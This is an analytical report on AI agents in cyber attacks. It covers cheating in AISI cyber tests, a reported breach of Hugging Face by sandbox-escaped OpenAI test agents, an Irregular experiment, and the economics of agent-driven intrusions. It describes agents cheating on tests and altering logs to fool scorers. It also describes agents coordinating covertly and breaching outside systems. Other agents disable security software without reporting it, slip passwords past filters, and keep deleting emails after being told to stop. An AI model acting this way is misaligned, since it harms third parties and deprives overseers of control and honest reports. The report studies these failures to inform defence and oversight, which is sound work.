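A model can sometimes complete a test in a way the testers have forbidden. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined for this behaviour tried to cheat in cyber tests. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems outside the exercise. According to The Decoder, the rate of cheating ranged from 7.8 percent of attempts for Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. AISI treats its figures as minimums because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

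AISI reads the logs before it publishes a result, and it knows of no successful cheating in its published scores. Cheating is therefore unlikely to explain the completed ranges, although nobody can rule out unnoticed cheating. Asking the models would not settle the question, because they did not reliably admit to cheating.

Some shortcuts that tests forbid would still be useful to a criminal. For example, intruders routinely attack a neighbouring system when the intended route is too hard. Rules against this keep scores comparable, but they may also lower the score of an agent that would do well outside the test. Finding a published solution, by contrast, shows nothing about a model's ability to attack a real company, because no such solution exists for that company.

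### The forecast of highly autonomous agents

The forecast of "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents" describes systems that would run complex attacks on well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight. That is a much higher standard than any cyber range sets, and meeting it would require several capabilities that the published AISI range results do not measure.

| Capability | What the ranges do instead |
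|---|---|
| Choosing targets and getting in | AISI sets the goal and provides the first access |
| Staying hidden from defenders who respond | Nobody acts on detections |
| Keeping a campaign going for weeks or months | The attempt ends when the token budget runs out |
| Coordinating many copies across several operations | AISI scores one attack on one network |
| Obtaining money and computing power | The testers pay for both |
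| Recovering after someone shuts part of the system down | Nobody tries to shut it down |
| Improving its own methods as defences change | The defences stay the same |

Other tests cover parts of this list. CyScenarioBench includes defences that respond to attacks, and AISI introduced RepliBench in 2025 to look for early signs that models could copy themselves and keep running. But a model that passes a separate test of each ability could still fail when it needs them all in the same month.

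A month of full-time work is about 160 hours, eight times the estimated 20 hours a human would need for "The Last Ones". If an agent completed each 20-hour stretch 80 percent of the time and could not recover from a failure, it would complete the month about 17 percent of the time (0.8^8). The 80 percent rate is probably too high for a well-defended network.

The forecasters' rough guess is that such systems will become feasible between 2028 and 2030. They extended the trend in the length of task that models can complete, which had been doubling every seven or eight months. AISI has since cut its own estimate of the doubling time from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend too. AISI measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need, and counts a model as able to do tasks of a given length if it would succeed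 80 percent of the time.

Four and a half doublings take three years at the slower rate but only about 21 months at the faster one, so the forecast may be too cautious. But AISI's trend comes from short, self-contained tasks. Only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview solve these six so often that AISI can't tell where their limits are. The trend shows rapid progress on such tasks, but it is a weak basis for predicting when a system will be able to hide from defenders for months.

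The forecast also assumes that the agents do almost everything themselves. They would need fewer capabilities if an operator paid for the servers and restored the system after a shutdown, or if criminals avoided well-defended networks. Unattended attacks could therefore become common long before a system exists that can do almost everything itself.

### How far success in a range carries over to a real network

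There is a good argument that success in AISI's simulated ranges carries over to weakly defended real networks. AISI builds the ranges around problems common in real companies, such as outdated software, faulty settings and reused passwords. An agent that can exploit these in a simulation can probably exploit some of them in a real network. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) call the completed ranges a "harbinger", but acknowledge that the ranges cover only small, weakly defended networks.

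Agents have also got into real systems during tests. Anthropic searched the logs of cyber tests and found four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. In July 2026, agents in an AISI test targeted real people and a public software project, though AISI's *Incident Report* says the most serious attempts failed. AISI also had several models examine a copy of its research platform with the same defences as the original, and every model found something worth fixing. These weaknesses had not been planted for a test, though finding a weakness is easier than completing an attack.

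One counterargument is that AISI designs every range with a route to the goal, but a real network may have no route that the agent can use. In that case, persistence only wastes money and attracts attention. The agent also has to get into a real network first, and many real attempts fail at that point, as the campaign against 1,200 websites suggests.

Defenders make a bigger difference. If they had a 5 percent chance of noticing and stopping the agent at each of 32 steps, an agent that would otherwise always finish would finish about 19 percent of the time (0.95^32), and one that would otherwise finish 80 percent of the time would finish about 16 percent of the time. Mittelsteadt and colleagues also argue that modest improvements in detection could sharply reduce an attacker's chances. An agent might behave more quietly if alarms had consequences, but tests on a range where they have none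 can't show whether it would.

The ranges are good evidence that an unattended agent can take over a small, poorly defended network once it is inside, and AISI draws the same conclusion. The ranges are much weaker evidence about well-defended networks, and the failures on "Doing Life" suggest that even basic protections can prevent a complete attack. This favours thieves, who can try many companies until their agents find a small, poorly defended network.

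## Errors that cannot be undone and whether human approval prevents them

An irreversible error is a mistaken action whose effects nobody can undo. Even a competent agent can make one by carrying out the wrong action quickly and well, and a person who checks afterwards is too late to prevent it. False reports and lost records mostly waste the agent's time, so having a person catch them matters less as models improve.

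An agent often can't tell in advance whether an action is reversible. A company whose customer database is deleted may recover in an afternoon if it has a recent backup, but may go out of business if it doesn't. An agent in an unfamiliar network may not be able to tell whether such a backup exists.

### Who bears the cost

| Who suffers | Typical irreversible errors | Operators most able to ignore them |
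|---|---|---|
| The operator | Exposing the intrusion, losing access for good | Thieves with many other targets |
| The target | Destroying data that has no backup, stopping an urgent service | Attackers who want nothing further from the target |
| Third parties | Entering or damaging systems outside the intended scope | Most criminals |
| States | Provoking a military response by mistake | Most criminals |

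An authorised tester has to answer for most of these consequences, which a thief can ignore. A tester whose agent crashes a hospital's booking system has harmed the client, and the contract probably doesn't cover harm to the hospital's suppliers.

All four rows apply to states. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes a US presidential memorandum from summer 2026 that sets up a programme in which private companies carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups, under federal control. If intelligence agencies can't show that a group is tied to a foreign government, the programme is to assume that it isn't. Companies could therefore attack a group that secretly works for a state, and that state might take the operation for an attack by the United States. The memorandum bars operations likely to kill or seriously injure people, but it doesn't exclude AI agents. A person approving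 each of the agents' steps would not catch this error, because the error is in the choice of target.

### The Hugging Face incident

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of agents harming an outside company without their operator intending it. It began with ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full abilities before deciding which safeguards they needed, so it ran the test without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated environments without direct internet access.

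Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and told them to use only one specified weakness for each task. About 95 percent of the agents in the later attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

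Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

#### What the agents did

The agents were not supposed to communicate. But they shared a server that supplied software packages, and on 8 July one of them began using it as a message board. About 1,200 agents joined over the next five days and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents also reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the same server.

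On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that someone had left in a public dataset. Around 700 agents then took part in the break-in. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and copied four private code repositories. They went from running code on one machine to administrator-level control over several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

The two investigations differ on the motive. In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) concluded that the models were trying to get the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues think most agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks, but they wrongly assumed that the scorer would read their logs and disqualify them. They could have got full marks without the attack by submitting the answers they had.

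In their reasoning logs, the agents often acknowledged that Hugging Face was outside the task. Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). One agent could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines. It held back because of "huge ethical risks", but kept using the stolen credentials. The agent, not a human, decided against what could have been the most destructive step of the attack.

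Agents also made irreversible errors that harmed themselves. Some sought to force their test environments to restart, and one offered to try. That agent never came back, and the others posted warnings not to repeat the experiment. A group with hundreds of copies can lose one in learning that an action is irreversible, but a similar experiment could do a company lasting harm if agents run it on the only copy of something.

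#### How the companies found out

Hugging Face, which uses language models to sort security alerts, was the first to notice the intrusion, through a combination of signals. It had shut the agents out by 13 July. A large share of them had already stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended their runs. OpenAI can't have stopped them because of the intrusion, since it did not yet know about it.

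Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) said that an autonomous agent system had driven the attack "end to end", but the company did not know whose system it was or which model it used. Staff tried to use commercial models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models refused because the material looked like an attack. The staff instead used a downloadable model on their own machines. The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

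On 17 July, OpenAI, a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents attacking its own internal systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. On 20 July, the companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

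OpenAI first said that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This description fits the attack on OpenAI's own systems better than the intrusion at Hugging Face, which was over by then.

Much of the damage was reversible. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials, and found no sign of tampering with its public models. But nobody can undo the copying of private data, some of which the agents had moved into public datasets. The agents had also used four accounts on four other companies' services, so the damage extended to third parties.

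#### The lawsuit

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. California still sued OpenAI, and on 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta accused the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. Bonta wants a judge to declare OpenAI a public nuisance, order it to change its practices, and make it give up any profits from them, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

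California and OpenAI also disagree about whether the attack was predictable. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls it "entirely foreseeable". In its technical report, OpenAI blames a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". OpenAI's timeline partly supports California's claim. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. A month later, staff investigated another warning and let the test continue. These signs made an escape from the sandbox foreseeable, though perhaps not an attack by 700 agents on another company.

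A coalition of state attorneys general had earlier demanded more transparency from OpenAI. The experimental model was for internal research and OpenAI never intended to release it, although the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" it. Checking models only before they reach customers would therefore have missed this incident.

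### Offensive actions during routine work

OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test, but Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* describes agents that attacked the systems around them while doing office work. For the experiment, Irregular built a simulated company and gave agents three jobs in it. None of their standing instructions mentioned security or hacking.

In the first job, a lead agent asked another agent to fetch a document from the company's internal wiki. The system denied access, but the lead agent kept pressing until the other agent forged an administrator's access and retrieved the document.

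The second job was to download files to a backup server. One file was malware, and the server's security software blocked it. The agent searched the server, found an administrator's password, switched off the security software and completed the download without reporting the problem.

In the third, one agent wrote social media posts and another reviewed them. A malicious user asked for a post containing login credentials. The reviewing agent refused at first, but the writing agent argued that management had approved the post and that a delay would cost money. The reviewing agent then gave in, and the two agents disguised a password so that the company's filter would miss it.

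Irregular's statement that nobody asked the agents to hack anything is true of the first two jobs, but in the third a user did ask for the credentials, though not for a way past the filter. Irregular lists four likely causes: instructions that urged agents to find a way forward after errors, broad access to tools, obstacles that prompt workarounds, and agents encouraging each other to continue. These causes are common in ordinary business software, so the result probably applies outside the laboratory. In its summary, Irregular says only that the behaviour occurred in a "meaningful fraction" of runs, which is too vague to show how often a company should expect it.

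Irregular also cites a real case from February 2026. A coding agent trying to stop a web server hit an authentication barrier and, without asking anyone, found another way to get full control of the machine. As in the first two jobs, the agent's skill made matters worse, because a less capable agent would have reported that it was stuck.

### Arguments for keeping a person responsible

The simplest argument for human approval is that someone must answer for the damage, and an agent can't pay compensation or go to prison. The objection is that the law of agency ties this responsibility to what the person could have foreseen, and agents do things nobody foresaw. The dispute between California and OpenAI is partly about this problem. But holding someone responsible afterwards requires only an identifiable operator, which is much less demanding than having a person approve each step. California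 sued the company, and could have done so just as well if an employee had approved every command.

A stronger, ethical argument is that only a person should decide to harm someone, because a person can understand why it is wrong and refuse. The agents at OpenAI provide some support for this. Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns appeared in the agents' reasoning but rarely changed what they did. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it."

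People also do wrong because their colleagues do, so putting a person in charge doesn't guarantee a refusal. Agents occasionally refused too. One vetoed another's plan to email a researcher from a compromised system, and the second agent obeyed. Giving someone formal responsibility without enough time or information to use it is also dangerous. That person takes the blame for decisions the agents effectively made, and the victim is no safer.

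The law of war raises a more specific problem. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under guidance that the International Committee of the Red Cross issued in 2009, a civilian's act meets the causal part of that test if it causes harm in one step, or if it is an integral part of a concrete, coordinated operation that causes harm. Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, apply the test to three volunteer hackers:

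| What the hacker does | Result under the causal test |
|---|---|
| Writes an attack with a language model's help and launches it by hand | Direct participation |
| Approves each step that an agent proposes | Direct participation |
| Configures a group of agents with a goal, then leaves | Indirect participation by default |

The test fails in the third case because the agents make the harmful decisions after the person has left, and no one else takes part whose conduct the law could judge. The hacker is then treated like a worker in a weapons factory. On this reading, a hacker who leaves the agents unattended stays protected, while one who supervises them carefully can become a lawful target, which would give hackers a reason not to supervise.

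One objection is that the guidance already treats laying a mine as direct participation, even if the mine explodes long after the person who laid it has gone. Saito and colleagues answer that whoever lays a mine has fixed in advance the decision it carries out, whereas agents make their own decisions. This answer works well for a vague goal, such as disrupting a country's economy, but less well if the hacker names one bank and one system to shut down, which is much closer to laying a mine. Saito and colleagues recognise that this is a matter of degree and propose a five-level scale for how much the person decided at the start. They add that none of the technical tools for AI governance they examined records this.

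For states, the main argument for human approval is that someone must be able to stop an operation before it starts a crisis. The objection is that rivals will use agents without this restraint and gain an advantage. Just Security agrees that rivals won't wait, but argues that poor control over groups of agents justifies caution for now. The objection is also weaker for espionage, where a short delay rarely matters.

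### Whether approval works

All these arguments assume that the human reviewer can make a good decision. The evidence below comes mostly from incidents, which show how review can fail but not how often it does.

OpenAI's staff had a chance to intervene two weeks before the break-in. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual activity in the research network. The responders correctly traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test, which were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff had the main facts but misjudged how serious the activity was, and advised that there was no need to stop the run.

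A different decision that day might not have prevented the breach. On 5 July, after the server failed, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, fixed the flaws they had found and set up a replacement. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the messages between agents, so two human investigations in just over a week dealt with the immediate problem but missed the larger one.

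#### Brief and frequent reviews

Agents act too often for people to review every action. In its forensic analysis, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 actions in two and a half days, according to The Decoder. Reviewing them at ten seconds each would take one person about 49 of those 60 hours. A reviewer can read a command in ten seconds but can rarely work out what it would do in an unfamiliar network. At 30 seconds each, the review would take 147 hours, more than two people could do working around the clock.

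Reviewing only a few important steps is more practical, and the GTG-1002 operators did this in two to ten minutes per exploitation. But the dangerous step may not look important. For example, reading from a shared package server and leaving a file there are both routine. OpenAI warns that agents can combine weaknesses and permissions into a route that nobody would notice by assessing each one separately.

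Persistent agents also get more than one chance to have a harmful step approved. Suppose a reviewer rejects 90 percent of harmful requests, and the agent responds to each refusal by proposing a different harmful step. The chance that the reviewer approves at least one of ten such requests is about 65 percent (1 − 0.9^10), and a single approval is enough to allow an irreversible error. The agents in Irregular's experiment behaved somewhat like this hypothetical agent, since they treated a refusal as a problem to work around.

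#### Reviews that rely on the agents' account

A reviewer who reads a summary depends on whoever wrote it. Wijk and colleagues had this problem even though they were experts with far more time than an approver would have. They received roughly 1,300 logs, often millions of tokens each, which were too long to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to analyse them. These agents produced well over a thousand pages, often failed to highlight the most important findings, and made errors that the researchers did not notice for some time. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose log they were reading, which may have made its behaviour look better than it was.

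The full log isn't always reliable either. Some agents had found a way to make the log show one command while they ran another. Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in about 7 percent of the logs. These were small, obvious tests meant to deceive the automated scorer, not human investigators. OpenAI reports that no manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both findings can be true only if the researchers worked from different logs or OpenAI is describing different attempts. In either case, a person who approves steps from a log that agents can alter may approve a command that the agent isn't running.

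#### Approval that the agent can bypass

Some decision gates exist only in an agent's instructions, with nothing outside the agent to enforce them. Saito and colleagues describe a user who, in February 2026, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act on its own. The agent lost that restriction when its software condensed the record of the conversation, and it began deleting emails. The user was watching and repeatedly told it to stop, but it continued until the user physically shut the process down.

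### Making actions bounded, interruptible and recoverable

One option is to make safety depend less on approval. A reviewer's bad decision does less harm if agents can reach only certain systems, someone can stop them at any moment, and the owner can repair what they break.

OpenAI's plan after the incident follows this approach. It restricts what test agents can reach with two independent layers of network controls, and tries to prevent agents from changing those controls. Automated monitors examine the agents' reasoning and actions, and are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Responders are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

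On 27 June, the staff let the test continue because they saw no sufficient reason to stop it. Under the new rule, staff still decide whether a test continues after an alert, but they should let it continue only if they can show that the alert is false.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. With that much warning, an hour would have been plenty of time to stop the agents, but it would have been too long once the break-in was under way. Hugging Face's credentials appeared on the agents' message board 26 minutes after the agents first extracted data from its servers.

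Just Security proposes similar precautions for government operations, including shutdown controls, tamper-evident logs, and a short list of permitted targets. It also recommends rigorous testing beforehand and stronger penalties for negligent companies.

Each precaution has weaknesses. OpenAI had confined its agents to a sandbox, but they escaped. Researchers warn that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Interrupting an agent depends on monitoring it, but according to California's lawsuit, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

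OpenAI also found that its agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software of its commercial products. The same reduction would have left about seven of the 700 attackers in July. Seven might still have been enough for the breach, because a single agent found the first working credentials and later the first way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers.

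Recovery depends mostly on the victim. Hugging Face could rebuild its machines because it owned them and knew how they should work. A state whose agents damage a foreign network can't restore the other side's backups, and may not learn what the agents broke. The operator can limit that damage only beforehand, by restricting what the agents can do. A criminal has little reason to restrict them, so the target has to assume that the attacker won't stop the agents, and prepare to recover by itself.

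## How threat models change when one operator directs many agents

Defenders use threat models to decide which attackers to prepare for. Many of these models are based, at least implicitly, on the assumption that skilled intruders are scarce and won't bother with small firms. One operator directing many agents could undermine that assumption and several others. Observers disagree about whether this is a new threat or only a faster version of an old one.

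### The attacker's skill

Agents make it harder for defenders to judge an attacker's skill from the attack. Defenders often take a long intrusion that uses many techniques as a sign of a state or an experienced criminal group. TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* describes a novice who broke into 14 organisations with coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. The novice gave vague instructions, and the agents surveyed the targets, wrote the attack code and collected the data.

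Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls* (2026) reports a larger case, in which a Russian-speaking attacker used several commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. Amazon's threat analysts judged that the attacker had limited technical ability. Neither case shows how many other novices tried the same thing and failed.

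*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched each account's activity to MITRE's public catalogue of attack techniques and gave the account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds up the threat the user posed, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible harm. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second.

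The user's technical skill and the number of techniques used were both weakly correlated with risk, at 0.28 and 0.27 respectively. Each accounts for only 7 or 8 percent of the variation in risk. Guru and colleagues removed skill from the risk score before calculating its correlation, because skill would otherwise have correlated partly with itself. The GTG-1002 espionage group received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more.

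The highest-risk accounts stood out by using AI inside victims' networks. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used it to move between machines, and their risk scores averaged 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole sample. Most of the others used AI mainly to prepare for attacks, for example by writing malware. The study therefore doesn't suggest that most malicious users were already directing agents through whole intrusions.

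Guru and colleagues chose accounts for which they had enough detail, so the rise in risk applies to those accounts and not to all malicious use of Claude. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They treat each account as a separate actor, although one operator can hold several. Skilled operators who hid their purpose may be missing from the sample, which could make skill look less important than it is.

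The score also measures something narrower than danger to a victim, since an account can score highly for building a harmful program that nobody ever used. Guru and colleagues intended this, so that a worrying case would not score zero because one component was missing, but the score therefore does not predict whether an attack will succeed. The weak correlation shows that skill is a poor guide to how much an account's use of AI worried Anthropic. A novice with agents may still be much less likely than an expert to get into a given network.

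### The number of simultaneous targets

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models the growth in attacks by multiplying the number of attempts per attacker by the number of attackers, then comparing the result with and without AI. If each attacker makes ten times as many attempts and the number of attackers doubles, there are 20 times as many attacks. The modelled scenarios generally show an increase, but they are forecasts, not counts of real attacks.

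The campaign against 1,200 websites shows how a small company can become one of the extra targets. In Fagerland's report for NorForge (2026), the agents' tasks appear to come from an automated pipeline. A typical task covered online shops in four countries with traffic between 200,000 and 1.5 million, and software had already checked that each shop could take orders. With such a pipeline, the hacker can add another hundred shops with very little thought. A shop can end up on the list even if its owner is right that nobody has a reason to attack it in particular.

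### Cost per attempt and tolerance for failure

Fagerland estimated that the website campaign used about $5,000 worth of AI services, according to Claims Journal. With about 100 breaches in about 1,200 attempts, the figures work out as follows:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per breach | $5,000 / 100 | $50 |
| Cost per attempt | $5,000 / 1,200 | about $4 |
| Success rate | 100 / 1,200 | about 8% |

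Radar Digital gives a similar cost, around $5 per project. NorForge itself estimated the success rate at about 10 percent, which is compatible with 8 percent because all the inputs are rough.

The $50 covers only the AI, not servers, the hacker's time or the work of turning access into money. Fagerland thinks the hacker aimed to gain lasting access to shops' payment systems and profit from it later. If so, the $50 paid for access but not yet for a completed theft. The figure is also based on the agents' own reports of success. If half of those were false, each real breach would have cost $100.

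Wiz, a cloud security company, and Irregular found that agents could complete sophisticated hacking challenges for under $50 in model costs, according to Fortune's *AI has made hacking cheap* (2026). The same tasks would typically cost close to $100,000 if people did them. The $50 figure is for solving a test challenge, and its similarity to the cost of a breach in the website campaign is a coincidence.

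*Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), a mathematical model of attackers and defenders, gives a simple condition for when an attack pays:

*b*(1 − *p*) > *c*

Here *b* is what a successful attack is worth to the attacker, *p* is the chance that the defender blocks an attempt, and *c* is the cost of each attempt. The table shows the success rate an attacker needs to break even at $4 per attempt and, for comparison, at an invented cost of $1,000, which would pay for 23 hours of a person's work at about $43 an hour.

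| Value of a breach | Break-even rate at $4 | Break-even rate at $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.8% | Never pays |
| $5,000 | 0.08% | 20% |
| $50,000 | 0.008% | 2% |

If a breach is worth $5,000, defenders can make the $1,000 attack unprofitable by blocking just over 80 percent of attempts, but they would have to block more than 99.9 percent to do the same to the $4 attack. Attackers can therefore profit even from unreliable agents. If only 4 percent of attempts in the website campaign had succeeded, a breach would have cost about $100 instead of $50, which is still little compared with the thousands of dollars a thief might expect to make from it.

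A second campaign had a much lower success rate. *Autonomous AI agent scans 460 targets, exposes hacking infrastructure after error* (CybersecAsia, 2026) reports that a Chinese-speaking criminal used an agent to scan about 460 targets and breached three organisations, less than 1 percent of the total. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because scanning a target usually takes less work than a full attempt. But even at $4 per target, each breach would have cost only about $600.

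Cheap attempts also change when supervision is worthwhile. If a person who earns $30 an hour spends ten minutes reviewing each attempt, the review costs $5, more than the agents' work, and brings the total to about $9. It lowers the cost per breach only if it more than doubles the success rate, so a thief with plenty of targets would do better to skip it and attack more shops. A thief who is running out of targets has more reason to review each attempt. If each breach is worth $5,000, raising the success rate by one percentage point adds $50 per attempt on average, ten times the cost of the review.

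### Why the calculation fails against one well-defended target

An operator who needs to get into one particular network can't make up for a failure there by attacking someone else. Retrying may not make up for it either. At 8 percent per attempt, 27 attempts would give a 90 percent chance of success for a little over $100, but that assumes every attempt is independent and equally likely to work.

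Neither condition is likely to hold. The 8 percent is an average over many online shops, and a well-defended ministry is probably much harder to enter than most of them. If the ministry has no weakness the agents can use, the 27th attempt will fail for the same reason as the first. Failed attempts also warn the defenders. Suppose each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, and each failure has a 20 percent chance of prompting the defenders to shut the agents out permanently. The operator's chance of ever getting in is then about 5 percent (0.01 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.8)), however much it spends.

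Consistent with this reasoning, the attacker in the firewall campaign moved on to softer targets after meeting stronger defences, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A spy who wants a particular ministry's mail can't switch to an easier target.

### Speed

A threat model also assumes that defenders have a certain amount of time to respond, which depends on how long one intrusion takes. An operator who directs many agents may complete more intrusions in a week without completing any single one faster.

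In the website campaign, a successful break-in took around 23 hours, long enough for an attentive company to notice. If all 1,200 attempts took that long, an average of about 55 must have been running at once during the three weeks. The campaign was large because the agents worked in parallel.

Other intrusions moved much faster. In one of the data thefts that Anthropic attributes to suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, the attacker went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A company that reviews its security alerts every morning might catch a 23-hour break-in before it succeeds, but would probably find a three-hour one only after it was over.

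### What an attack reveals about its author

Analysts have traditionally used an attacker's methods to help identify them. Those methods are weaker evidence if a student, a thief and an intelligence service can all use the same models and scaffolds. Anthropic now considers intent more useful than sophistication for telling states from criminals. But intent is hard to infer early in an intrusion, because a spy and a thief may both begin by stealing passwords. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* also predicted that attackers would benefit from greater obscurity in the short term, until defenders developed better methods of analysis.

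Agents can also expose their operators, because they keep detailed records. TechRadar reports that the novice who broke into 14 organisations left logs that revealed the person's identity and location in Ethiopia. The criminal who scanned 460 targets lost sensitive files through an accidental leak. The 14 exposed control panels that Fagerland linked to the website campaign held records of more than 1,100 attack projects. A researcher who finds an operator's server can learn a great deal about who is responsible, even if the victims learn little.

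Defenders can't count on this, because researchers mostly find careless operators. Fagerland saw no obvious state-sponsored intrusions on the panels and assumes that states know how to secure their own panels.

### The case that this is only a faster old threat

Some operators have gained little from AI except speed, and hardly enough of that to justify rewriting a threat model. Russian-speaking hackers used an AI coding tool in attacks on seven companies, according to eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says*. Many commands failed at first, and the hackers had to refine their instructions. Eyal Sela of Gambit Security, which investigated the attacks, thought AI had probably made the group "30, 40, 50 percent faster". At 50 percent, a group that attacked two companies a month could attack three.

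The techniques in Anthropic's September 2026 cases were also familiar to defenders, but such techniques can exploit flaws that defenders don't yet know about. The activist who attacked European political parties used a previously undocumented flaw in common website software to get into at least four sites. Anthropic reports that the GTG-10007 espionage group's agents found more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment in one month. Installing every available update does not protect a company from a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about.

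Google observes that agents leave noisy traces, which is a better argument for continuity, although Riley notes that this applies only for now. The traces help organisations that monitor their networks, but a small shop with no security staff may never look at them.

Basic defences evidently also still work, since they sent the firewall attacker elsewhere, but they worked partly by making other organisations look like easier targets. When people did all the work, a neglected network could go years without a break-in because no capable intruder got round to it. Now that an attempt costs $4, someone may try all of these networks.

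John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, expects agents to create "a scaled, faster adversary", Cybersecurity Dive reports. A large bank already expected capable attackers, so the threat is mostly familiar, but the bank now has less time to respond. Even ten-year-old techniques pose a new threat to a small firm whose best protection was that nobody would spend a week attacking it.

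### AI providers as a point of detection

Commercial agents also give defenders an advantage they don't have against an intruder working by hand. The agents' instructions and results pass through the AI provider's systems, so the provider may see attacks on dozens of victims who know nothing about each other. Banning the operator can interrupt all of those attacks at once. During the website campaign, agents broke into about five companies a day. Stopping it ten days earlier would have spared nearly 50 companies, if the hacker couldn't switch to another account or model.

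Anthropic and Google both use this position. Google disrupted several recent campaigns by disabling accounts and other assets, according to SecurityBrief. On its most capable models, Anthropic also tries to block some prohibited requests immediately, including ransomware development and mass data theft, as Guru and colleagues explain. Blocking a request can prevent the harm, while a ban often comes later. The activist had got into at least 14 organisations before Anthropic disrupted that campaign.

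Defenders can't inspect a provider's records and don't know how quickly the provider would notice an attack, so a threat model that relies on the provider includes an assumption they can't test. A provider also sees only part of an operation if the operator divides the work among several companies' models, as the hacker in the website campaign appears to have done.

#### Stolen keys

An API key is a code that lets software use a paid service under a customer's account. Anthropic explains that someone who steals a key to an AI service can sell it, use computing power at the owner's expense, and hide their identity, because the activity appears to come from the owner. The thief then pays nothing for an attempt that would otherwise cost $4 in AI use, and the owner may get the bill.

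The activist's campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. In both cases the keys came from Anthropic's customers, not its own systems. SecurityBrief describes a related method in which an intruder switched on AI services inside a victim's cloud account, then tried to get more computing power there.

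A provider can still examine the activity on a stolen key, but cutting off the key also cuts off a legitimate customer, and the thief may have other keys. Criminals now run a market in stolen AI access, where buyers also risk being cheated. One group advertised discounted access to Claude but secretly ran a different model and stole its customers' login details. Threat models that list a company's valuable assets now need to include its AI keys.

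#### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on private machines, where the provider can't ban them. exploit_agent relied partly on such models. Forlini reports that Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told Fortune that open models can be harder to set up but cost less than closed models of similar ability.

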